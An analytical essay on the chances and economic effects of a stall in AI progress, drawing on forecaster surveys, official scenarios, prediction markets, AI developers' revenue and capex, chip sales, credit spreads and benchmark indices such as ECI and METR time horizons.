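| Scenario | Yearly growth for ten years, cautious | Yearly growth for ten years, optimistic | Growth after that |
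|---|---|---|---|
| Stall with a bust | About 2.0% | About 3.6% | About 1.7% |
| Stall while money still flows | 2.1% | 3.7% | About 1.7% |
| Slowdown | 2.2% | 4.7% | 1.7–2.7% |
| Continued progress | A little over 2% per person (Jones and Tonetti, historical pace) | 18–30% once AI automates most work (Korinek and Suh; *GATE*) | From 2.5% per person in 2075 to growth that keeps accelerating |

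## How likely forecasters think a stall is, and what growth they attach to it

In growth models, the US economy grows roughly 2–4% a year in the decade after a stall, but the models don't include the probability of a stall. Forecasters rarely estimate it either. The closest thing to an estimate is in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 survey in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked five groups of people how capable AI would be by 2030 and how fast the US economy would grow as a result.

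### The survey's three scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The results usually combine the two AI groups as "AI experts".

Respondents had to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing which of three descriptions best matched AI at that time. AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the task about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

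| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can do better |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a workable new solution to a hard problem | Rapid improvements in fields such as solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
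| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, more slowly than most people | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters' average probability | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public's average probability | 41% | 41% | 18% |

AI experts gave "slow" an average probability of 38%, almost the same as economists did. But the economists disagreed a lot with each other. A quarter of them gave "slow" less than 17%, and another quarter gave it at least 60%.

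None of the three scenarios is a stall. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI makes useful progress beyond its 2025 level. Anyone who expected AI to stop improving at once would presumably have chosen "slow", so the 39% includes both an early stall and years of gradual improvement. A stall that began in 2029, after several years of good progress, would count as "moderate" or even "rapid".

### Modest growth, even with remarkable AI

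For the five years to 2030, the median economist expected the US economy to grow 2.0% a year in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. The median forecast without any assumption about AI progress was 2.5%, so these forecasts imply that slow progress would lower annual growth by about half a percentage point. The 2.0% is also close to the cautious estimate for a stall from Acemoglu's formula.

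The groups differ more about the late 2040s. The ranges in the table run from the median pessimistic forecast (10th percentile) to the median optimistic forecast (90th percentile).

| Group | Yearly growth in the late 2040s, all things considered | Yearly growth in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
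| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

In the slow scenario, economists expected output per hour to grow 2.0% a year in the late 2040s, barely faster than the 1.9% of 2025. They expected 3.0% in the moderate scenario and 4.0% in the rapid one. The US economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with $43.7 trillion on the path the economists expect.

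When economists explained why AI could outperform every freelance programmer yet add only about a percentage point to growth, they most often pointed to how slowly earlier technologies, such as electricity, had spread. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and the time it takes to build power plants. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

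The survey also asked about a public programme that would spend about $120 billion a year on AI. Economists thought it would add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, more than any of the other five policies in the survey. But they gave a median 15% chance that the US would adopt something like it by the end of 2026. That low figure is a reason not to count on public money after a bust, although the economists were not forecasting what a government would do in that situation.

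### What the forecasters disagree about

Cunningham concluded from published forecasts that people disagree mainly about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance of economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

| Source of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
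| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' own stated uncertainty. Differing views of AI's effect on the economy account for about 50 times as much of the disagreement between economists as differing views of the pace of AI progress. The shares of variance for 2050 are nearly the same as these.

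If one economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another gives it 20%, and both think it would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.1 points. But the middle half of economists' forecasts for the slow scenario alone runs from 1.5% to 2.2%, a range of 0.7 points.

Disagreement about AI progress looks unimportant partly because these economists think progress has little effect on growth. The variance from this disagreement is proportional to the square of the growth that rapid progress would add, which is about one percentage point in the published figures. If every economist expected ten points instead, that variance would be 100 times as large and would exceed the variance from disagreement about economic effects. Cunningham's collection includes forecasts of 18% and 30% growth, so both conclusions could be right about the forecasters they cover.

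The scenarios are also broad. Two people who answered for "rapid" may have imagined quite different AI capabilities, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be about AI. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics than described.

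### A forecaster who expects 32% growth

One of the superforecasters, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, was "shocked" by the results. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), this forecaster gives slow progress a 3% chance and rapid progress a 49% chance, and expects the US economy to grow 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 11% and 85%. Twenty years of 32% growth would make the economy about 260 times as large, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5%.

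The reasoning is that more workers produce more output, and human-level AI would be like a very rapid increase in the number of workers. New companies run mostly by AI wouldn't have to wait for existing firms to reorganise, so the slow spread of electricity would be a poor guide to how fast AI would spread. Growth would then depend on how fast factories could build robots.

The forecaster suspects that many respondents imagined rapid progress until 2030 and then a halt, which would keep their later forecasts normal. If so, the consensus for 2050 already assumes a stall, much as Cunningham found for older forecasts. One economist wrote that growth would fall back once industries were saturated with AI. The forecaster also suspects selection bias, since only 30 of the roughly 2,200 AI industry professionals on the invitation list took part. Employees who expected the most from AI may have been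 too busy to spend a day on a survey.

Both suspicions are reasonable, but neither comes close to justifying 32%. That figure requires machines to replace most human labour, including physical work, during the 2030s, and robotics is well behind the rest of AI. The argument better supports a warning about where a stall might happen. The forecaster doubts that growth would return to normal if AI stopped improving after reaching human level. Korinek and Suh's model has a similar threshold.

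### Stalls and slowdowns in official scenarios

Unlike the survey, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich countries, describes a stall. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

If progress stalls, the best AI of 2030 would closely resemble that of 2025. It would complete half of the programming tasks that take a person four hours, up from two hours in 2025, and would still struggle with unfamiliar problems. Progress might stall because larger models stop being much better, or because developers run out of compute or data. Investors might also leave, in which case a bust would have caused the stall. The paper compares this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose sharply from 1930 to 1960 and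 then levelled off at about 500 knots because air resistance made higher speeds impractical.

If progress slows, each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 30% longer than the one before, and the horizon for programming reaches two days by 2030. In this scenario, developers have made the easy discoveries, and investors see lower returns from larger models. AI progress resembles the discovery of antibiotics, which was fast from the 1940s to the 1960s and much slower afterwards.

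Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities. The experts they consulted mostly expected AI in 2030 to match the slowing or continuing scenarios, though some thought a stall was plausible.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) doesn't include a stall at all. Even its lowest capability score means AI substantially better than that of June 2026, when the office published it. In two of its five scenarios, progress slows after 2028:

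- In "Slow Burn", compute is scarce, current designs reach their limits, and developers lack good data for many specialised jobs. AI adds little to economic growth.
- In "Open Frontier", international conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Businesses switch to cheaper open models and adopt AI more widely, which brings a modest economic gain.

Both scenarios include a market correction in 2028. In "Slow Burn", credit tightens and many start-ups collapse, but the largest technology companies cope and Britain avoids a recession. AI progress is still slow in 2030, though the market has mostly recovered, and developers concentrate on infrastructure and on turning existing models into products. The Government Office for Science doesn't consider this slowdown a stable outcome, because researchers would keep looking for new designs, which could later bring sudden breakthroughs. It treats the likelihood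 of each scenario as outside its scope.

### Which descriptions AI has already overtaken

The OECD paper came out in February 2026 but used evidence only up to October 2025. According to the Government Office for Science, METR measured a 12-hour time horizon for software tasks in the month the paper came out, so the paper's stall scenario for 2030 was already out of date.

| Description of AI in 2030 | Position in December 2026 |
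|---|---|
| OECD stall: four-hour programming tasks | Overtaken by February 2026 |
| OECD stall: struggles with new problems | Overtaken in mathematics |
| OECD slowdown: researcher-level reasoning in mathematics | Already reached |
| OECD slowdown: two-day programming tasks | Not yet reached, but close |
| Survey's "slow": half of eight-hour freelance software jobs | Probably reached, though real jobs are messier than METR's tasks |
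| Survey's "slow": rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Overtaken in mathematics |
| Survey's "slow": robots with limited household skills | Still plausible, because robotics lags behind |
| UK slowdown: weak at new insights and open-ended work | Overtaken in mathematics, still plausible for strategy and negotiation |

The OECD's "two days" seems to mean 48 hours of work, because its figure for continued progress, 24 days, is roughly what eight doublings of a two-hour horizon would give. Going from two hours to 48 takes about 4.6 doublings. The best models have already passed 16 hours, which is three doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, as it has recently, it would reach 48 hours by mid-2027, three years earlier than in the slowdown scenario.

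Older scenarios have proved less accurate. In "The Plateau", by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), models in 2026 still make mistakes in basic reasoning, and American investment stalls.

AI can no longer stall at its 2025 level, which changes what the survey's 39% means. AI's digital abilities already match much of the "slow" description, so a panel in 2030 would now choose "slow" mainly if those abilities had barely improved since 2026, or if it gave robots a lot of weight. If Karger and colleagues repeated the survey today, "slow" would probably get a lower probability, but a larger share of that probability would represent a real stall. A related panel of experts in February 2026 already gave rapid progress a higher chance than the survey's respondents did, though its growth forecasts were almost the same.

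### What people bet on

Prediction markets do produce probabilities. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and costs 22 cents implies a chance of about 22%.

Manifold's play-money market *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* is the most direct bet on a fizzle. In December 2025, its odds were 38% for Singularia, 36% for Futurama, 10% for AI-Fizzle, 9% for AI-Dystopia and 7% for Paperclipalypse. The rules repeat Aaronson and Barak's descriptions of the five worlds, and Manifold's moderators will choose the winner in 2150 based on their own opinions. One trader asked whether a world war that ended AI research would count as a fizzle, and the rules don't settle that.

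The 10% is weak evidence because the contracts pay out in 2150. Someone certain that AI won't fizzle could pay 90 for a contract that will be worth 100, a return of less than 0.1% a year, while someone certain that it will fizzle could pay 10 for the opposite contract and earn about 1.9% a year. Neither has much reason to correct a wrong price. The market's creator also says the date is too late for people betting for profit.

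Forecasters can learn more from questions that settle soon. Anthony (2018), in *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the index's value at the end of 2021, so Metaculus could check their forecasts within four years.

Polymarket, where people bet real money, has a market on whether the AI bubble will burst in 2026. The price implied a 21% chance in early June, according to ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?*, and a 22% chance in late July, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. The July price had risen 5.4 points in a day on about $2,500 of trading, so a few small bets may have moved it.

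The rules are strict, requiring three conditions from a list to be met within 90 days. One is that Nvidia's shares fall by half from their record price, and another is that the shares of a major supplier such as TSMC or ASML do the same. The Nasdaq's 12% fall this autumn was far smaller than that. Even a lasting cut in data-centre spending might not meet the conditions if share prices held up.

Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* had much looser rules and a higher probability, 36% in December 2025, with very few traders. It resolves yes if seven large technology companies lose at least 20% of their peak value over three months, or if the Nasdaq-100 falls 15% over three months and major news outlets blame an AI bubble.

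*If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* gives a chance of more than 90% that AI investment and AI shares will fall sharply within five years and stay down for at least three months. This is far higher than Polymarket's figure partly because it covers a longer period. A 21% chance every year would add up to 69% over five years. A fall of only three months is also too short to count as a bust.

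Few prediction markets cover investment itself. In June 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave an 87% chance that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would raise their combined capex by at least 30% this year. That now looks almost certain, because the four plan to spend at least $720 billion. Even with Oracle included, their 2025 total was about $448 billion, and a 30% rise on that would be $583 billion.

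A forecast by FutureSearch deals with the opposite event, a pullback in AI capex in 2026. Its rules don't count slower growth as a pullback, so they would exclude the slowdown that the bank UBS expects in hyperscalers' capex, from 76% growth in 2026 to 25% in 2027. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google have each abandoned multibillion-dollar data centres because of local opposition. Read literally, the rules might count those cancellations as a pullback even while total spending rises.

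## Revenue, chip orders and borrowing as warning signs

Anyone can check the state of the boom in company accounts, chip orders and loan prices, but these react at different speeds. Loan prices move within a day, revenue figures come out weeks after a quarter ends, and chip deliveries can keep rising long after customers begin to lose interest.

### Revenue at the AI developers

Revenue is the most direct financial evidence that customers find AI models worth paying for. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% to 47%, but at 47% a quarter, revenue would still multiply by 4.7 in a year.

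Growth rates usually fall as companies get bigger, but Anthropic also added less revenue in dollars in the third quarter ($5.4 billion) than in the second (nearly $7 billion), so its size doesn't fully explain the lower rate. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million, but without them growth would still have been only just over 50%.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, a Chinese news report, puts its growth in the previous quarter at 18%. These figures make it possible to estimate the two companies' combined revenue:

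| 2026 revenue, in billions | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.7 | $11.6 | $17.0 |
| OpenAI | $5.7 | $6.7 | $10.0 |
| Combined | $10.4 | $18.3 | $27.0 |
| Combined increase | | $7.9 (76%) | $8.7 (48%) |

The totals are approximate because the companies count revenue differently. But combined revenue grew by slightly more dollars in the third quarter than in the second, so some of the growth that Anthropic lost probably went to OpenAI.

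By December, OpenAI's annualised revenue was a disappointing $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). Some early users disliked GPT-6.2, and Google's new Neon model was gaining customers. Flat revenue at one developer can therefore result from continued AI progress, if a competitor has released a better model.

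Annualised revenue is also an unreliable measure. A company calculates it by scaling up its revenue for a quarter, a month or even a day to a full year. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) explains that OpenAI combines current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. Six weeks later the figure was $50 billion, and *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes the revision partly to different accounting. Multiplying the third quarter's actual revenue by four gives $40 billion.

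Quarterly revenue is more reliable but reveals a plateau later. If OpenAI's annualised revenue stays at $50 billion from October through December, its fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion, still 25% more than in the third quarter. The plateau would first appear in the figures for early 2027.

Revenue is a poor guide to whether models are improving. Wider adoption could keep revenue rising for years even if AI progress stalled, and price cuts could flatten it while models improved.

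### Money from outside the AI industry

Some revenue comes from investors rather than from people who use AI. Suppose a venture capital fund puts $100 million into a start-up whose customers pay it $20 million. The start-up pays Anthropic $80 million for access to its models, and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 million for compute. Anthropic and Amazon together report $140 million of revenue, but the start-up's customers paid only $20 million.

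Most circular revenue depends on the fund rather than on how good the models are, so a fall in it is a sign of financial trouble rather than of a stall in AI progress. Growth in it is equally weak evidence that AI is succeeding.

Anthropic's share prospectus shows that the two kinds of money are hard to separate. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* reports that 47% of the company's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, up from 11% in 2023. Both companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its compute and compete with it.

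That doesn't make the 47% circular, because other businesses buy Anthropic's models through these platforms. Amazon and Google collect the money and keep about 16 cents of each dollar. Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue. OpenAI says this inflates Anthropic's figures, but subtracting the fees would have reduced Anthropic's 2025 revenue by only about 8%.

Dependence on a few customers is a bigger concern. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Investors have speculated that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, programming tools that also offer competitors' models, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). If so, Anthropic could lose a lot of revenue quickly even if total demand for AI did not fall.

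Consumer subscriptions are some of the best evidence of outside demand, since people pay for them with their own money. OpenAI's consumer revenue, which comes mostly from subscriptions, is about half of its total and grew by 20% in the third quarter, while its revenue from business customers doubled. Business customers therefore accounted for about three quarters of the total increase, and it is harder to tell where their money comes from.

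### How much revenue a year of capex needs

The four largest hyperscalers expect to spend about $730 billion on capex in 2026. A rough calculation shows how much revenue would pay for it, if all of it went on AI data centres:

1. By the usual rule of thumb, $548 billion goes on chips and other IT equipment, and $182 billion on buildings.
2. Suppose the equipment lasts five years, the buildings last 20, and investors want a return of 8% a year. Equal yearly payments would come to $137 billion for the equipment and $19 billion for the buildings, or $156 billion in total.
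3. Suppose 50% of AI revenue is left for these payments after electricity, staff and all other costs. The required revenue is then about $310 billion a year.

Both the life of the equipment and this margin make a large difference:

| Life of the equipment | Revenue needed each year at a 50% margin | At a 30% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $460 billion | $770 billion |
| 5 years | $310 billion | $520 billion |
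| 6 years | $270 billion | $460 billion |

A margin of 50% is plausible but may be generous. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute costs for the first half of the year were $12.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. The cloud companies had to pay for electricity and staff out of this money. Anthropic also says it earns more than two dollars for each dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. That would put compute costs below half of revenue, so Anthropic must be counting them differently in that figure.

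At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together have revenue of $108 billion a year. That understates the money available, because hyperscalers also sell AI to other customers and use it to improve search and advertising. Some of the hyperscalers' capex also isn't for AI. But current revenue also has to pay for chips bought in earlier years.

If only revenue above $108 billion a year can pay for the 2026 capex, covering it would take about $1,560 billion of that extra revenue over five years, assuming the equipment lasts five years and the margin is 50%. Revenue growth of 50% a year would bring in about $1,600 billion extra, which is just enough. Growth of 25% a year would bring in only $570 billion, leaving almost two thirds of the cost uncovered, because growth compounds.

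A continuing boom would need much more revenue. If capex were $1 trillion a year for five years, the required revenue would reach about $2.1 trillion in the fifth year, somewhat below TS Lombard's estimate for 2030. Starting from $108 billion, revenue would have to grow by just over 80% a year. At half that growth rate, it would reach about $600 billion, less than 30% of the required amount.

The two developers' revenue is growing much faster than 80% a year, so growth could slow considerably before the boom became unaffordable. But there is much less room for a slowdown if chips last three years or price wars continue.

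### Chip sales and spending plans

Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips, so its sales are a good measure of how much hardware the industry is receiving. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up 20% from the previous quarter and 103% from a year earlier, and expects about $130 billion in the current quarter (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026).

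Nvidia's forecast implies revenue growth of 12%, but the current quarter has an extra week (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Revenue per week would rise only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. This isn't yet a sign of weak demand, because the forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China and Nvidia often beats its own forecasts.

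Nvidia also raised its revenue growth forecast for the fiscal year ending January 2028 to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Revenue for the current fiscal year will probably be $400–440 billion, so the forecast implies an average of about $175–190 billion a quarter in fiscal 2028. If sales stayed near $130 billion a quarter, the shortfall would be obvious by mid-2027.

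Nvidia also relies less on hyperscalers than it did a year ago. They bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products last quarter, about 70% more than a year earlier, but sales to all other data-centre customers, including neoclouds and industrial companies, grew by 195% to $47.5 billion. That raised the other customers' share of data-centre sales from 31% to 44%. Wider demand would be good news if it came from manufacturers and banks, but neoclouds would have to stop buying if they could no longer borrow.

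Nvidia's orders from its own suppliers are an earlier sign of the demand it expects. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a quarter, which would cover more than three years of production costs at last quarter's rate. Nvidia clearly doesn't expect demand to collapse, but if it's wrong, it would owe money for chips it couldn't sell.

TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, publishes its sales every month, so a fall in AI chip orders could show up in those figures before it appeared in Nvidia's quarterly accounts. But while TSMC's most advanced factories are full, other customers may take any capacity Nvidia gives up, so a small drop in AI orders could leave TSMC's total sales unchanged.

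Dollar figures also combine the number of chips, their price and their power. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This measure matters most for AI progress, but it is an estimate and is published some time after the sales.

If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, spending has to grow about 80% a year for compute to keep doubling every nine months. The hyperscalers' capex has recently grown at close to that rate, 84%. If capex grew by only 25% in 2027, as UBS expects, investment would still be rising, but purchases of compute would grow 75% and take about 15 months to double.

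Capex plans indicate demand further ahead than chip sales do. The four largest hyperscalers' combined forecast for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then slipped to $720–740 billion in October. By Fitzgerald's count, they had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. That leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, close to the $210 billion spent in the third, which was 22% more than in the second. Late deliveries explain Microsoft's part in this pause. Formal plans for 2027 totaling close to $1 trillion would show that the pause was temporary.

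### Cancelled data centres and chip rents

A cancelled data centre is a sign of weak demand only if the owner no longer wants the compute. A company that moves a project to escape local opposition still needs the same chips. It would be more worrying if owners gave up sites that already had permits and power connections, and nobody else wanted the sites.

Chip rents react faster, because the owner of an idle chip can cut its rent the same day. Falling rents can be misleading too, because better chips should push down the rent for a given chip by about 29% a year even in a healthy market. Advertised rents may also leave out private discounts.

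Comparing short-term rents with long-term ones avoids part of this problem. Anthropic says in its prospectus that compute on short commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, and it attributes most of its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million to these costs. Customers usually get a discount for a long commitment, but a large gap suggests that chips are still scarce. In a glut, owners would offer idle chips for less than the rents in their old contracts.

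### Why signed commitments move late

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments outside that total. The $895 billion alone equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

These contracts show what Anthropic expected when it signed them. Suppose a developer orders chips in 2026 for delivery in 2028, and its customers start to leave in 2027. The chipmaker's sales and spending on the building both keep growing for another year. Someone who looked only at orders would see no sign of trouble until the developer failed to pay.

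Anthropic's customers have committed to spending far less than Anthropic has. Its prospectus lists about $10.8 billion of contracted sales not yet delivered as of June, roughly one eightieth of its own commitments. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Growth in those contracts would be a better sign of lasting demand than growth in Anthropic's own orders.

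Some commitments are less binding than their size suggests. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, or about $45 billion in all. But either side could end the agreements with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026), so Anthropic was bound to pay less than $4 billion at any one time.

Such exits seem uncommon. According to 程, Anthropic had committed $518 billion as of an earlier version of its prospectus and couldn't cancel 80% of it. But even a firm contract is worth only what the buyer can pay, so orders could hold up for a long time and then fall suddenly.

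Adding up commitments across companies also exaggerates the boom, because it can count the same data centre three times, as Anthropic's promise to rent compute, Amazon's promise to lease the building and Nvidia's order for chips. New commitments per quarter are a better warning sign than the total, since a developer that has lost confidence can stop signing new contracts long before it stops paying for existing ones.

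### The amount and price of borrowing

Debt as a share of capex shows how much the boom depends on lenders. This year's bond sales by the four largest hyperscalers equal 28–37% of their capex. Brill expects their cash flow after capex to fall to minus $200 billion in 2027. If that happens and capex reaches $1 trillion, they would have to cover a fifth of it with savings or outside money.

This share could fall because revenue has caught up with companies' spending, which would be good news, or because lenders have turned them away, which would be bad news. The cost of borrowing helps distinguish between the two.

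A bond's "spread" is the extra interest it pays over a government bond of similar length. If a company pays 7.3% and the government pays 5.3%, the spread is two percentage points. The spread separates fear about the company from general changes in interest rates. At October's government rates, the 15% that some neoclouds have paid would be a spread of almost ten points.

Lenders can also buy insurance against default through contracts called credit default swaps. Suppose it costs $500,000 a year to insure $10 million of a neocloud's debt, and lenders would recover 40% after a default. The insurer would lose $6 million in a default, so the price implies a chance of default of about 8% a year, or 35% over five years.

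The true chance of default would probably be lower than the insurance price implies, because insurers charge extra for taking on risk. Banks that have lent a lot to data centres may also buy insurance to reduce their exposure, which pushes up the price even if no borrower has become weaker. But the price of insurance on weaker borrowers, such as Oracle and the neoclouds, should still rise before anyone misses a payment. The price for Microsoft's debt might hardly move until a crash was well under way.

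CoreWeave's shares react to the same risks and are easier to follow. Their fall after news about OpenAI's revenue shows how quickly doubts about a developer affect its suppliers' share prices. The fall doesn't show whether lenders will refuse to refinance CoreWeave's debts, and a refusal would affect the supply of compute much more than a lower share price.

### Delayed share offerings

Companies often delay selling shares when they can't get the price they want, so delays can be an early sign that investors are losing interest. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027 and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and its target valuation.

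But Anthropic raised about $79 billion in November by selling 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). By early December the shares were trading 45% above that price. Investors are still willing to put enormous sums into AI, and OpenAI's difficulties seem to come mostly from investors' doubts about OpenAI itself. The $79 billion would cover only about 9% of Anthropic's commitments, though, so the company may need to raise money from investors again.

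A failed share sale wouldn't stop research immediately. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has about $130 billion left, according to Forlini's source. At that rate the money would last almost three years, though managers would probably cut spending well before then. Investors could therefore lose interest in a developer long before its new models got worse.

### What a slowdown and a fizzle would look like

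A bust while models were still improving could produce the same credit losses and falling chip sales as the start of a stall in AI progress. The difference would become clearer over several years. Calm credit markets wouldn't prove that AI had recovered, because lenders might have written off their losses and moved on to other industries.

| Indicator | When it moves | In a slowdown | In a fizzle |
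|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from outside customers | Weeks after each quarter ends | Keeps growing, but less quickly | May grow for years, then levels off at most developers |
| Computing power of chips sold | After orders placed months or years earlier | Doubles every 15 months or more, instead of every nine | Falls, then mostly replaces worn-out chips |
| Hyperscalers' capex plans | Up to a year before the spending | Rise by less each year | Fall and stay low, even at companies with plenty of cash |
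| Short-term chip rents | Within days | Fall to about the level of long-term contracts | Drop towards running costs if adoption can't fill the existing chips |
| Spreads and default insurance | Within a day | Rise for neoclouds, with little change for hyperscalers | Rise sharply, then may recover without new lending to AI |
| Share offerings | Weeks or months | Strong developers still raise money | Few AI companies list, even when other industries do |

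## Model releases and capability measures, and how to read the signs together

Tests of AI models can show whether the models are still improving, which chip sales and loan prices can't. But tests produce false alarms of a stall too, and the best-known false alarm came in late 2024, just as progress was speeding up.

### An index made from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for AI models. Once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores stop rising even if the models keep improving. To avoid this, Epoch AI combines at least four benchmark scores per model into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on more than three dozen benchmarks across models. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, according to the website Globaia.

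The record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Earlier kinds of model had improved by 6 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*.

The index looked stalled for part of this year. Its record rose only from 161.7 in late April to 162.5 in mid-August, although the trend implied a gain of more than four points. Then GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the trend.

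In an earlier and much longer lull, the record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The fastest improvement so far came afterwards, so those four flat quarters did not mark the end of AI progress.

Small movements in the index mean little. Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in August, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to more than five months of progress at the recent pace. Epoch AI also recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, so older scores can shift by a few points. If it were slow to add harder benchmarks, the index would flatten even if models kept improving.

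### Time horizons near their ceiling

Easy tests are a more serious problem for METR's time horizon. METR introduced a harder set of tasks in January 2026, but acknowledged that even this set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). Suppose one model can handle 20-hour tasks and its successor 80-hour tasks. If hardly any test tasks take longer than 16 hours, both models will pass nearly all of them, and their scores will barely differ even though the time horizon has doubled twice.

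The estimates are also imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The top of that range is nearly four times the bottom, a difference equal to about eight months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

Gaps in the data can also make progress falsely appear to have stalled. METR tests some models long after their release and skips others, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When Metavert read the data in early October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May. A chart of those results would have shown nothing new for five months, even though GPT-6 Astra came out during that time.

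A real slowdown in this measure wouldn't be surprising. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, predicted that time horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. They couldn't keep increasing it so fast once it took up a large share of their compute.

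### Whether bigger training runs still help

The best technical evidence of a stall would be a series of larger training runs that produced hardly any improvement. Epoch AI compares models' capabilities with the compute used to train them, which helps to distinguish gains due to extra compute from gains due to better software. In a stall, both kinds of gain would shrink.

Developers can also measure progress in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's "loss" falls as the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. Perplexity expresses the same result on a different scale. On average, a model with a perplexity of four is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations.

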